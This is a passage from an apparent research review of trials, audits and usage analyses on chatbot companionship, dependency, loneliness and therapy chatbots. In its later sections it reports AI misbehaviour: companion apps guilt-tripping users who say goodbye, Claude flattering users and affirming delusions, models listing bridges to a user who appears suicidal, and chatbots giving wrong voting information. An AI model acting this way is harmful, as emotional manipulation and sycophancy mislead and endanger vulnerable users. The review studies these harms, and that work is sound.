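Kirk and colleagues examined whether individuals came to want the AI more while liking it less. They drew two trend lines for each person, one for how likeable and engaging the person found the model and one for separation distress. Both lines rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without feeling more separation distress. The remaining 23% came to like it less but felt more separation distress, a pattern the researchers called a signal of dependency formation.

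They then calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

With relationship-seeking models, about one more person in every 23 showed the pattern than with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference between emotional and political conversations was the same size. It rose to one more person in every 11 when relationship-seeking models in emotional conversations, the combination closest to how people use a companion chatbot, were compared with a formal model discussing politics. The reported odds imply that about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern. This combined result also has the strongest statistical support, while the difference between relationship-seeking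 and relationship-avoiding models is only just statistically significant.

The definition of dependency is loose. Among people who spent a month discussing issues such as taxes with a deliberately cold chatbot, 18% still counted as showing signs of it. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, not its size, so a person qualifies if their liking slips from 70 to 69 and their sadness rises from 20 to 22.

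The calculation doesn't show that these people had lost control of their use or suffered because of it, so the pattern isn't behavioural addiction. "Harm" is the standard epidemiological term, but here it means only that the trends in wanting and liking diverged. The finding is still an important early warning that this can happen within a month in ordinary adults, and that a companion-like chatbot makes it more common. If the same held for millions of users, serious trouble in even a small proportion would affect many people, but the trial doesn't show whether any would develop it.

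### Well-being after a month

People felt slightly better (2.5 points out of 100) straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a formal one, but that advantage shrank over the month. By the end, friendliness had made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05), so even a small effect is unlikely. It also made no clear difference to a measure of loneliness and social connection.

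This comparison shows that a friendlier AI did people no more good than a colder one, but not whether either was better than no AI. The people who had only one session provide a rough substitute for a group without AI. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who spent the month on emotional topics, and worse than that of people who spent it debating policy. But people weren't randomly assigned to the studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

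In the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Perhaps going over one's problems every weekday is tiring, or perhaps debating policy issues such as housing is good for people.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik found clearer signs of harm. They randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The group assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life, more depressed in mood and more isolated than the control group. The researchers had recorded their plan in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* just before the trial began in January 2026, which makes it less likely that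 they picked out the bad results afterwards.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that companion-like use can make people lonelier, and it should count for more than the null results from trials in which everyone used AI. However, the control group had no daily task, so part of the effect could come from a month of enforced self-examination, which people might also have found depressing without AI. A journalling group like Li's would have helped to settle this. Self-examination explains the rise in isolation less well than the possibility that AI took up time people would otherwise have spent with each other.

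The participants were also following instructions. Someone who turns to a chatbot on a bad night may get more from it than someone who has to come up with a personal topic every day, even when nothing is wrong.

### Two weeks without AI

In the spring and summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

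Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This effect is small and would move a person of average loneliness past about 4 in every 100 others. The two-week group also felt better supported, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw people in person more often, by 0.18. In their daily reports, the gap in social contact widened over the two weeks. Emotional state and general well-being didn't improve, and working hours didn't change.

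Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Most used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that AI had been replacing small requests to other people. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the written comments mentioned anything like this, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations.

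Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out people who would refuse that offer. Those people might include a person who can't sleep without talking to ChatGPT or a programmer who needs it for work. Giving up AI could be much harder or more useful for them than it was for these volunteers.

The groups also earned different bonuses, $80 for staying off AI for two weeks and $5.71 for staying off it for one day. The extra money probably didn't make people more cheerful, since their emotional state didn't improve. But people who gave up AI for longer may have wanted to report that it had done them good, which is harder to rule out.

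Giving the control group one day without AI was a sensible precaution. Both groups installed the same software and gave up AI for a time, so the control group had less reason to feel left out and drop out. But this means the trial compares two weeks without AI to one day. If a single day helps at all, the result slightly understates the benefit of two weeks.

Even so, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who had less money to lose. If the people who stayed in the one-day group were lonelier than those who left, the benefit would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout and got similar estimates, but this works only to the extent that the things they measured predict who leaves. Of the two-week participants who completed the trial, 81% avoided AI completely. The main analysis includes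 people who broke the rules, so the effect of full abstention may be somewhat larger.

Two weeks after the trial, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey. The two-week group reported using AI less than the controls, but usage records from those who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups. The benefit may have lasted because people kept up their renewed contacts, or people may have been more likely to answer if the break had gone well for them.

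### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | What the researchers compared | When they measured loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | The same people before and after a chat | Within minutes | Fell by 6 to 9 points out of 100 |
| UBC Psychology (Li's trial) | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | After two weeks | Fell only with a fellow student |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Companion chatbot or word games | Over three weeks | No significant difference |
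| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and different topics | After four weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendlier or colder chatbot | After four weeks | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | After 28 days | Higher with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | During the two weeks | Lower without AI |

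The studies that found relief measured it within minutes, and none of the longer trials contradicts them. A woman who tells a chatbot about a miserable day may well feel better fifteen minutes later, but if she would otherwise have called her sister, she may also be slightly lonelier by the end of the month. An experimenter would find a benefit by asking her after fifteen minutes, and a harm by comparing her month with that of someone who called a sister instead.

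The null results from Fang and from Kirk are weaker evidence about the effects of chatbot use than they seem. Everyone in those trials used a chatbot nearly every day, so any harm or benefit common to all chatbots would have cancelled out. The two large trials that compared more AI with less both found that the group with less was less lonely. One trial added personal conversations and the other mostly took away help with tasks, so their agreement across such different uses is fairly persuasive. However, the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which did include a group without chatbot conversations, found no effect on general mood.

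The amount of use may also matter, since five or ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for other people. The participants in Zhao's trial had chosen for themselves how to use ChatGPT, often over a long period. Those who had held an account longest benefited most from the break, but the benefit did not depend on how long they used it each day. This suggests that the habit of asking AI first may matter more than the time spent using it, though a trial of beginners would be unlikely to detect that.

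None of these trials specifically recruited isolated people. The benefits of giving up AI seem to depend on having somebody else to ask, and the students who became less lonely each had a willing partner of their own age. A housebound person with no relatives nearby has less human contact for a chatbot to displace, so using one every evening could be worthwhile even if the relief lasts only for that evening. It would be worth much less if a neighbour or volunteer were willing to phone instead.

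## Clinical trials of chatbots built for therapy

The chatbots in the companionship trials only had to be good company, but a therapy chatbot is meant to make patients better. Its developers usually give it clinical content, most often from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them anxious or low. They design it for a particular group, such as adults with depression, and have software or staff watch for signs of danger. They also name the outcome it should improve, usually a score on a standard questionnaire, so a trial can test whether it works. A general assistant may sometimes give equally good advice, but its developers have not set out to reduce depression.

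### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, NEJM AI, 2025). The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

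According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression, 31% in those with anxiety and 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder. Users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a human therapist. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, gives the effect on depression as 0.845 standard deviations, a large effect by convention. These results are for a supervised chatbot, since staff read the conversations and contacted participants when a message suggested danger or Therabot had given unsuitable advice.

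The percentages compare people with their own starting scores, and people often join a trial when they feel at their worst. Suppose the average depression score falls from 16 to 8 with a chatbot and from 16 to 12 on a waiting list. The chatbot users have improved by 50%, but half of that improvement would have happened anyway.

The remaining 4 points may still overstate the chatbot's benefit. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and some put off looking for other help because treatment is on its way. If they would otherwise have reached a score of 11, the chatbot's real advantage is 3 points. People who get the chatbot also know it, and hope may affect how they rate themselves. Still, many people with depression wait months for a therapist, so a waiting list is a realistic comparison for them.

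### A generative chatbot against a scripted one

Older therapy chatbots choose from replies that people wrote in advance, which makes them safer but more rigid. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with generative AI in 160 adults over two weeks. Half used a scripted version of the chatbot Woebot. The others used a version in which text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote most of the generated text.

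In the generative version, software checked each message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others before passing it to the model. If it found any, it offered the user a list of helplines instead of passing the message on. Other filters caught off-topic messages and harmful replies, and the model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice.

The researchers recorded no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind caused by the app. They read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, though one told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one. But satisfaction and feelings of closeness were about the same for both versions. The trial didn't measure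 whether either version relieved symptoms.

The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. If one user in 100 came to serious harm, a group of 81 would have a 44% chance of containing no such case. Woebot's maker funded the trial, and its employees ran it.

### Trials against other treatments

The largest recent trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to one of three groups for 12 weeks. One group used Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, and clinicians reviewed any messages that its software flagged. Another attended weekly group therapy led by a psychologist, and the third stayed on a waiting list.

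| Group | Anxiety at the start (0–21) | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

After 12 weeks, Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety was about 2.1 points, but its users improved by only 0.9 points. The rest of the gap came from rising anxiety among the other participants. The trial began in April 2025 and probably overlapped with Israel's war with Iran that June, which might explain the rise. Protecting people from such a rise is a real benefit, though it may not carry over to calmer times.

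Surprisingly, group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. The groups had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes, so each person could speak for four or five minutes on average. Kai's users had 82 minutes a week of individual attention. Kai may therefore have beaten a weak form of therapy. On depression, both treatments beat the waiting list, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither helped with post-traumatic stress.

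Only 64% of participants answered the three-month follow-up. HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* notes that Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, although an assistant with no ties to the company assigned participants to groups. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, reports very similar figures for 995 students and seems to describe the same trial, so it isn't independent confirmation.

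A smaller trial tested whether a chatbot designed for therapy works better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT running GPT-4o, or to no treatment. The ChatGPT group was told to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. After three weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no treatment. Patients generally don't notice a change smaller than about 3.3 points. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being.

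The difference between the two chatbots was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so either could still be meaningfully better. But if larger trials also find no difference, the main argument for specialised chatbots will be safety, because a general assistant would relieve mild symptoms just as well.

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot running GPT-3.5 with trained psychology and psychiatry students who typed their replies. The researchers told participants in both groups that their therapist was an AI. After four weeks, neither group was clearly less anxious than a third group that received nothing. Participants felt they had benefited more from the human therapists, and prejudice against machines can't explain this because they all thought their therapist was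 an AI. With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covered the most trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria for including trials, and a new search in August 2026 found no more that met them. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included only chatbots with a generative component.

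| Review | Trials | Kind of chatbot | Improvement in depression (SD) | Improvement in anxiety (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | CBT, scripted or AI-based | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | CBT, two of them generative | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Generative, for any purpose | 0.49 | 0.43 (not significant) |

The averages suggest a moderate short-term benefit for depression and a smaller, less certain one for anxiety, but results vary widely between trials. Gong and colleagues estimate that the true effect on depression in a new setting could plausibly range from a very large improvement (1.23) to a slight worsening (0.13). In the nine trials that followed people up after treatment, the benefit for depression had shrunk to 0.32 and the benefit for anxiety was no longer clear. Gong and colleagues rated the evidence as low or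 very low in certainty, and Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias.

The average effect on depression was 0.49 in trials that used waiting lists or other inactive controls, and 0.60 in trials that used active ones. This is some evidence that waiting lists didn't exaggerate the benefit, but some of the active controls were as modest as an e-book, and the trials differed in many other ways. AI-based and scripted chatbots had similar effects on depression (0.52 and 0.59), so it isn't clear that generative chatbots offer enough added benefit to justify their extra risk.

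### General chatbots by a therapist's standards

Average symptom scores are a poor measure of how a chatbot handles a dangerous moment. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, several of Meta's Llama models and some commercial therapy bots. They gave the models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked them questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and larger and newer models did not reliably show less.

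The researchers also sent messages that a therapist would recognise as warnings. When a user claimed to be dead, which is a known delusion, models often failed to guide the person back to reality. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some systems named bridges. Sycophancy probably contributes to these failures.

*Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, a 2026 paper by a group of experts, warns against mistaking skill in conversation for clinical benefit. It cites a test in which GPT-4 answered 84% of psychiatry exam questions correctly, but its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In another test, only 39% of a model's positive psychiatric diagnoses were correct, so a person who asks such a model whether they have a disorder is too likely to be told that they do.

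In the review that reported Therabot's effect on depression, 78% of studies described at least one failure to detect a crisis, which doesn't mean that chatbots miss 78% of crises. Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and current ones may do better. But many tests consist of single messages or written cases, and a model that passes them could still fail after weeks of conversation with someone who is becoming delusional.

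### When heavy use is a good sign

Long conversations with a companion app may only show that it holds people's attention. Engagement is easier to justify as a goal for a treatment, because people who give up on it can't benefit. Many do give up. Across the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, the share of participants who completed the programme ranged from 3% to 94%.

In the Kai trial, students who sent more messages improved more. The loneliest students used Kai for 124 minutes a week, compared with 61 for the least lonely, and anxiety fell more among the loneliest. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students benefited more because they used Kai more. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people who find a treatment helpful tend to keep using it.

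In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. This is compatible with the Kai trial's findings because the two trials measured different things. The Kai researchers reported loneliness only at the start and didn't measure dependence. A lonely student could have become less anxious and also more dependent on Kai. Of Kai's users, 76% said they wanted to keep using it, but some may have meant that it was useful and others that they would struggle without it.

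To test whether users have become dependent on a therapy chatbot, researchers could randomly choose half of them to lose access at the end of treatment. A month later, the researchers could compare the two groups' symptoms, time with other people and use of the techniques they had learned. If those who lost access stayed well and barely missed the chatbot, their attachment had served its purpose. Returning symptoms would be harder to interpret, since symptoms also return when people stop taking a medicine that works. Strong distress at the loss, failed attempts to cut down beforehand and withdrawal from friends would be better signs of dependence.

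Researchers could also randomly limit some people's use. If people limited to 20 minutes a day recovered as well as those with unlimited access, the extra time wasn't helping them recover. The Woebot trial offers tentative evidence that less use can be enough. People exchanged fewer messages with the generative version than with the scripted one (an average of 267 versus 342) and were just as satisfied, perhaps because they could make themselves understood sooner.

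Therabot's developers think unrestricted access was one reason for its success, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Such access makes sense for someone who panics at three in the morning, but it is riskier for someone whose anxiety makes them keep asking for reassurance, like the boy who kept asking ChatGPT about his chemistry test. A CBT therapist would help him tolerate the doubt. A good therapy chatbot would sometimes decline to answer the same question again, and he might well use it less as a result.

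### Who the trials left out

The Kai trial excluded people with psychosis, acute suicidality or a severe psychiatric condition, and anyone already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The Woebot trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intention to do so. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Huang and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of diagnosed mental illness. None of these trials included children. Of the 26 studies of generative chatbots that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only one focused on adolescents and three on older adults.

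The results therefore apply best to adults with mild or moderate symptoms who volunteered to try an app. Therabot's participants were more seriously ill, but staff monitored them. Excluding people at high risk is sensible when nobody knows whether a treatment is safe, but it means that a clean safety record is almost no evidence of safety for someone who is psychotic or close to suicide. Such a person can use a general chatbot without any screening. A company that offers a therapy chatbot to the public could claim the safety seen in these trials only if it screened its users as the researchers did, or first tested the chatbot in higher-risk patients under close supervision.

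## Usage records, audits and surveys of users

Clinical trials would exclude many of the people who use ChatGPT. Companies keep records of what these people type, but outside researchers rarely see the records, so they test the products themselves or survey users about their lives.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In March 2025, alongside the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI released an analysis of its own records, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes running 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without any employee reading them. Each classifier is an LLM that answers a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem problems, problematic use and dependence. The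 other 20 ran only on conversations that a related broad classifier had flagged.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work, describes emotional engagement as rare. That is true on average, but among ChatGPT's voice users it was largely concentrated in a minority. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional engagement. In the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of all conversations.

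The emotional content of conversations with ChatGPT stayed level or declined over time for most power users, but it increased for a small group. The records can't show whether ChatGPT or problems in these users' lives caused the increase.

OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users. Power users were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups didn't. Those who did had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, so the classifiers' results agreed with what users reported. However, only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for this comparison.

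The study excluded anyone who reported being under 18. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

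| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so, as Platformer calculated, 0.15% came to 1.2 million people. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the same share still applied, the number would be:

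1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 people a week

The share may well have changed, since the model and its users have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved.

Platformer pointed out that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any given year, so any product with a billion users will have many users in crisis. The estimate of 1.8 million people therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. To tell whether ChatGPT makes such crises more or less common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. The estimate is more useful for showing how much depends on ChatGPT's replies. Even if ChatGPT responded well to 99% of these people, it would fail 18,000 a week.

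### How classifier errors distort rare events

Estimates this small are very sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. Suppose that p is the true share of users who are planning suicide, s is the share of them that the classifier catches, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = (p × s) + ((1 − p) × f)

Some of the users a classifier flags are at risk, and the rest are false alarms. If it flags 0.15% of all users and catches 80% of those at risk, the true number at risk depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate.

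| False-alarm rate | True share of users | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19% | 2.25 million |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.5 million |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | 750,000 |
| 0.14% | 0.01% | 150,000 |

If a classifier wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, two-thirds of its flags here would be false alarms, because so few people are planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its post didn't give error rates. Exact rates would also be hard to measure, since even experts disagree about these conversations. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

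False alarms matter less when the classifier is used to decide who should see a helpline number, because showing the number to somebody who doesn't need it does little harm, while missing somebody who does could lead to a death. The classifier can therefore be a good safeguard even if it raises too many false alarms to count people accurately.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

A chatbot can mislead someone without any sign of a mental health emergency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. An earlier Anthropic study, from June 2025, covered emotional uses of Claude but left out delusions and extreme use.

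Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of risk. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as that the user's colleagues are spying on them. It might also make moral judgements for the user, such as by calling a partner "toxic", or take over personal decisions and actions. In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent what appeared to be Claude's exact words, and came back for the next message. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before replying.

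The most common type of severe case, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Because software development accounted for about 40% of all use, a company that looks only at its overall average will underestimate the risk in personal conversations.

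In most cases of distorted beliefs, the user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. Claude didn't make anything up in these cases, but sycophancy would produce this pattern of agreement.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had materialized. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to go back and tell Claude.

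However, Claude itself classified the conversations, and the same problem with rare events applies. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a "severe" rating for a conversation that a person would call "moderate" would count as within one level.

Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted and regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but training on them risks reinforcing harm that users miss. In a test on 360 invented conversations, Anthropic's own reward model neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged the risky replies, which is better than the raw ratings would suggest.

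Risky conversations also became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New models came out shortly before the rise, but the researchers couldn't determine its cause. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer plain failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

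Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of a sample of conversations from March and April 2026. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. It often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. By these figures, about 1 conversation in 550 includes sycophantic relationship advice, which makes it much more common than the severe cases, though each instance matters less.

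Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% of conversations about other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. A user who objects to balanced advice is therefore more likely to receive flattery, and may mistake it for a reasoned revision of the advice.

### Guilt at the door, and wrong answers about voting

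In an audit, researchers test a product directly, much as a mystery shopper would. They send it many similar messages and count how often it shows the behavior they are studying. They don't need the company's records or permission.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) audited 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some replies said the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the chatbot, and others hinted at a photo or a secret. A few described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used any of these tactics, so a companion chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without pressuring the user to stay.

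The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, since people normally leave after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement, and even a reply such as "I told you I have to go" counted as engagement. People also said that manipulative replies made them more likely to abandon the app, so the tactics may not be profitable in the long run.

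The audit can't show that anyone designed the chatbots to behave this way, because a model trained on romantic dialogue, or on whatever keeps users writing, could become clingy without instructions. Text written by the company itself is stronger evidence of intent. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a notice that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts, which warned them that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared".

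Audits work best on questions with definite answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

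The 14% is a share of answers, and nobody knows how many voters saw a wrong answer or relied on one. Voters can check a registration deadline on an official website in a minute, but people check an answer only if they doubt it, and a confident reply gives them little reason to doubt it.

Chakarian reports on another test, in which ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers failed to alert parents. A survey of families could easily miss such a failure, because a parent who never got an alert wouldn't know one was due.

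### Asking Character.AI's users

Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated complete transcripts of their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But just over half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and users sought emotional or social support in over 80% of the donated chat sessions. People may be embarrassed to say they want companionship, or may have started using the app for entertainment and found companionship later. Either way, surveys that record only a main reason will undercount companionship.

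People who used the chatbots more intensely appeared at first to have higher well-being, and this was true of those who found their use meaningful or took pride in it. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially if companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. People who shared more sensitive information also had lower well-being, although confiding in other people is usually associated with feeling better.

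Diyi Yang, who leads the research group, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey can't show that AI use makes people lonelier, because low well-being may be the cause of heavy use (reverse causation). People may confide in a chatbot more because they feel wretched or have few friends to talk to. The finding about small social networks is still important, because companion apps are most often said to help isolated people, and the survey provides no evidence that heavy users among them are doing well.

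### The same users a year later

Following people over time should help show which came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months.

People who used chatbots more intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later, and also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Another 108 people had stopped using Character.AI.

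More engagement at the start didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later. The link was indirect. People with higher engagement at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. In standard deviations, the two steps multiply:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

The first number is the difference in time with other people associated with one standard deviation higher intensity of use. The second is the difference in well-being associated with one standard deviation more time with people. The result is so small that, even if it were entirely causal, a very large increase in chatbot use would lower well-being through this route too little for anyone to notice.

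The link might not be causal, either. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A student whose friends moved away in the spring could report more chatbot use, less company and lower well-being by the autumn. The study did account for how people felt at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which unhappy people were heavy users all along.

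Drop-out is another difficulty, since 63% of the original group didn't return. Suppose 1,000 people join a survey and 200 of them, or 20%, come to some harm. If 40% of the unharmed and 20% of the harmed answer a year later, the researchers hear from 320 and 40 people, and the rate of harm appears to be 11%. If the response rates are reversed because contented people lose interest, it appears to be 33%. Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of their estimates for differences between people who returned and those who didn't, but they couldn't fully correct for differences they hadn't measured.

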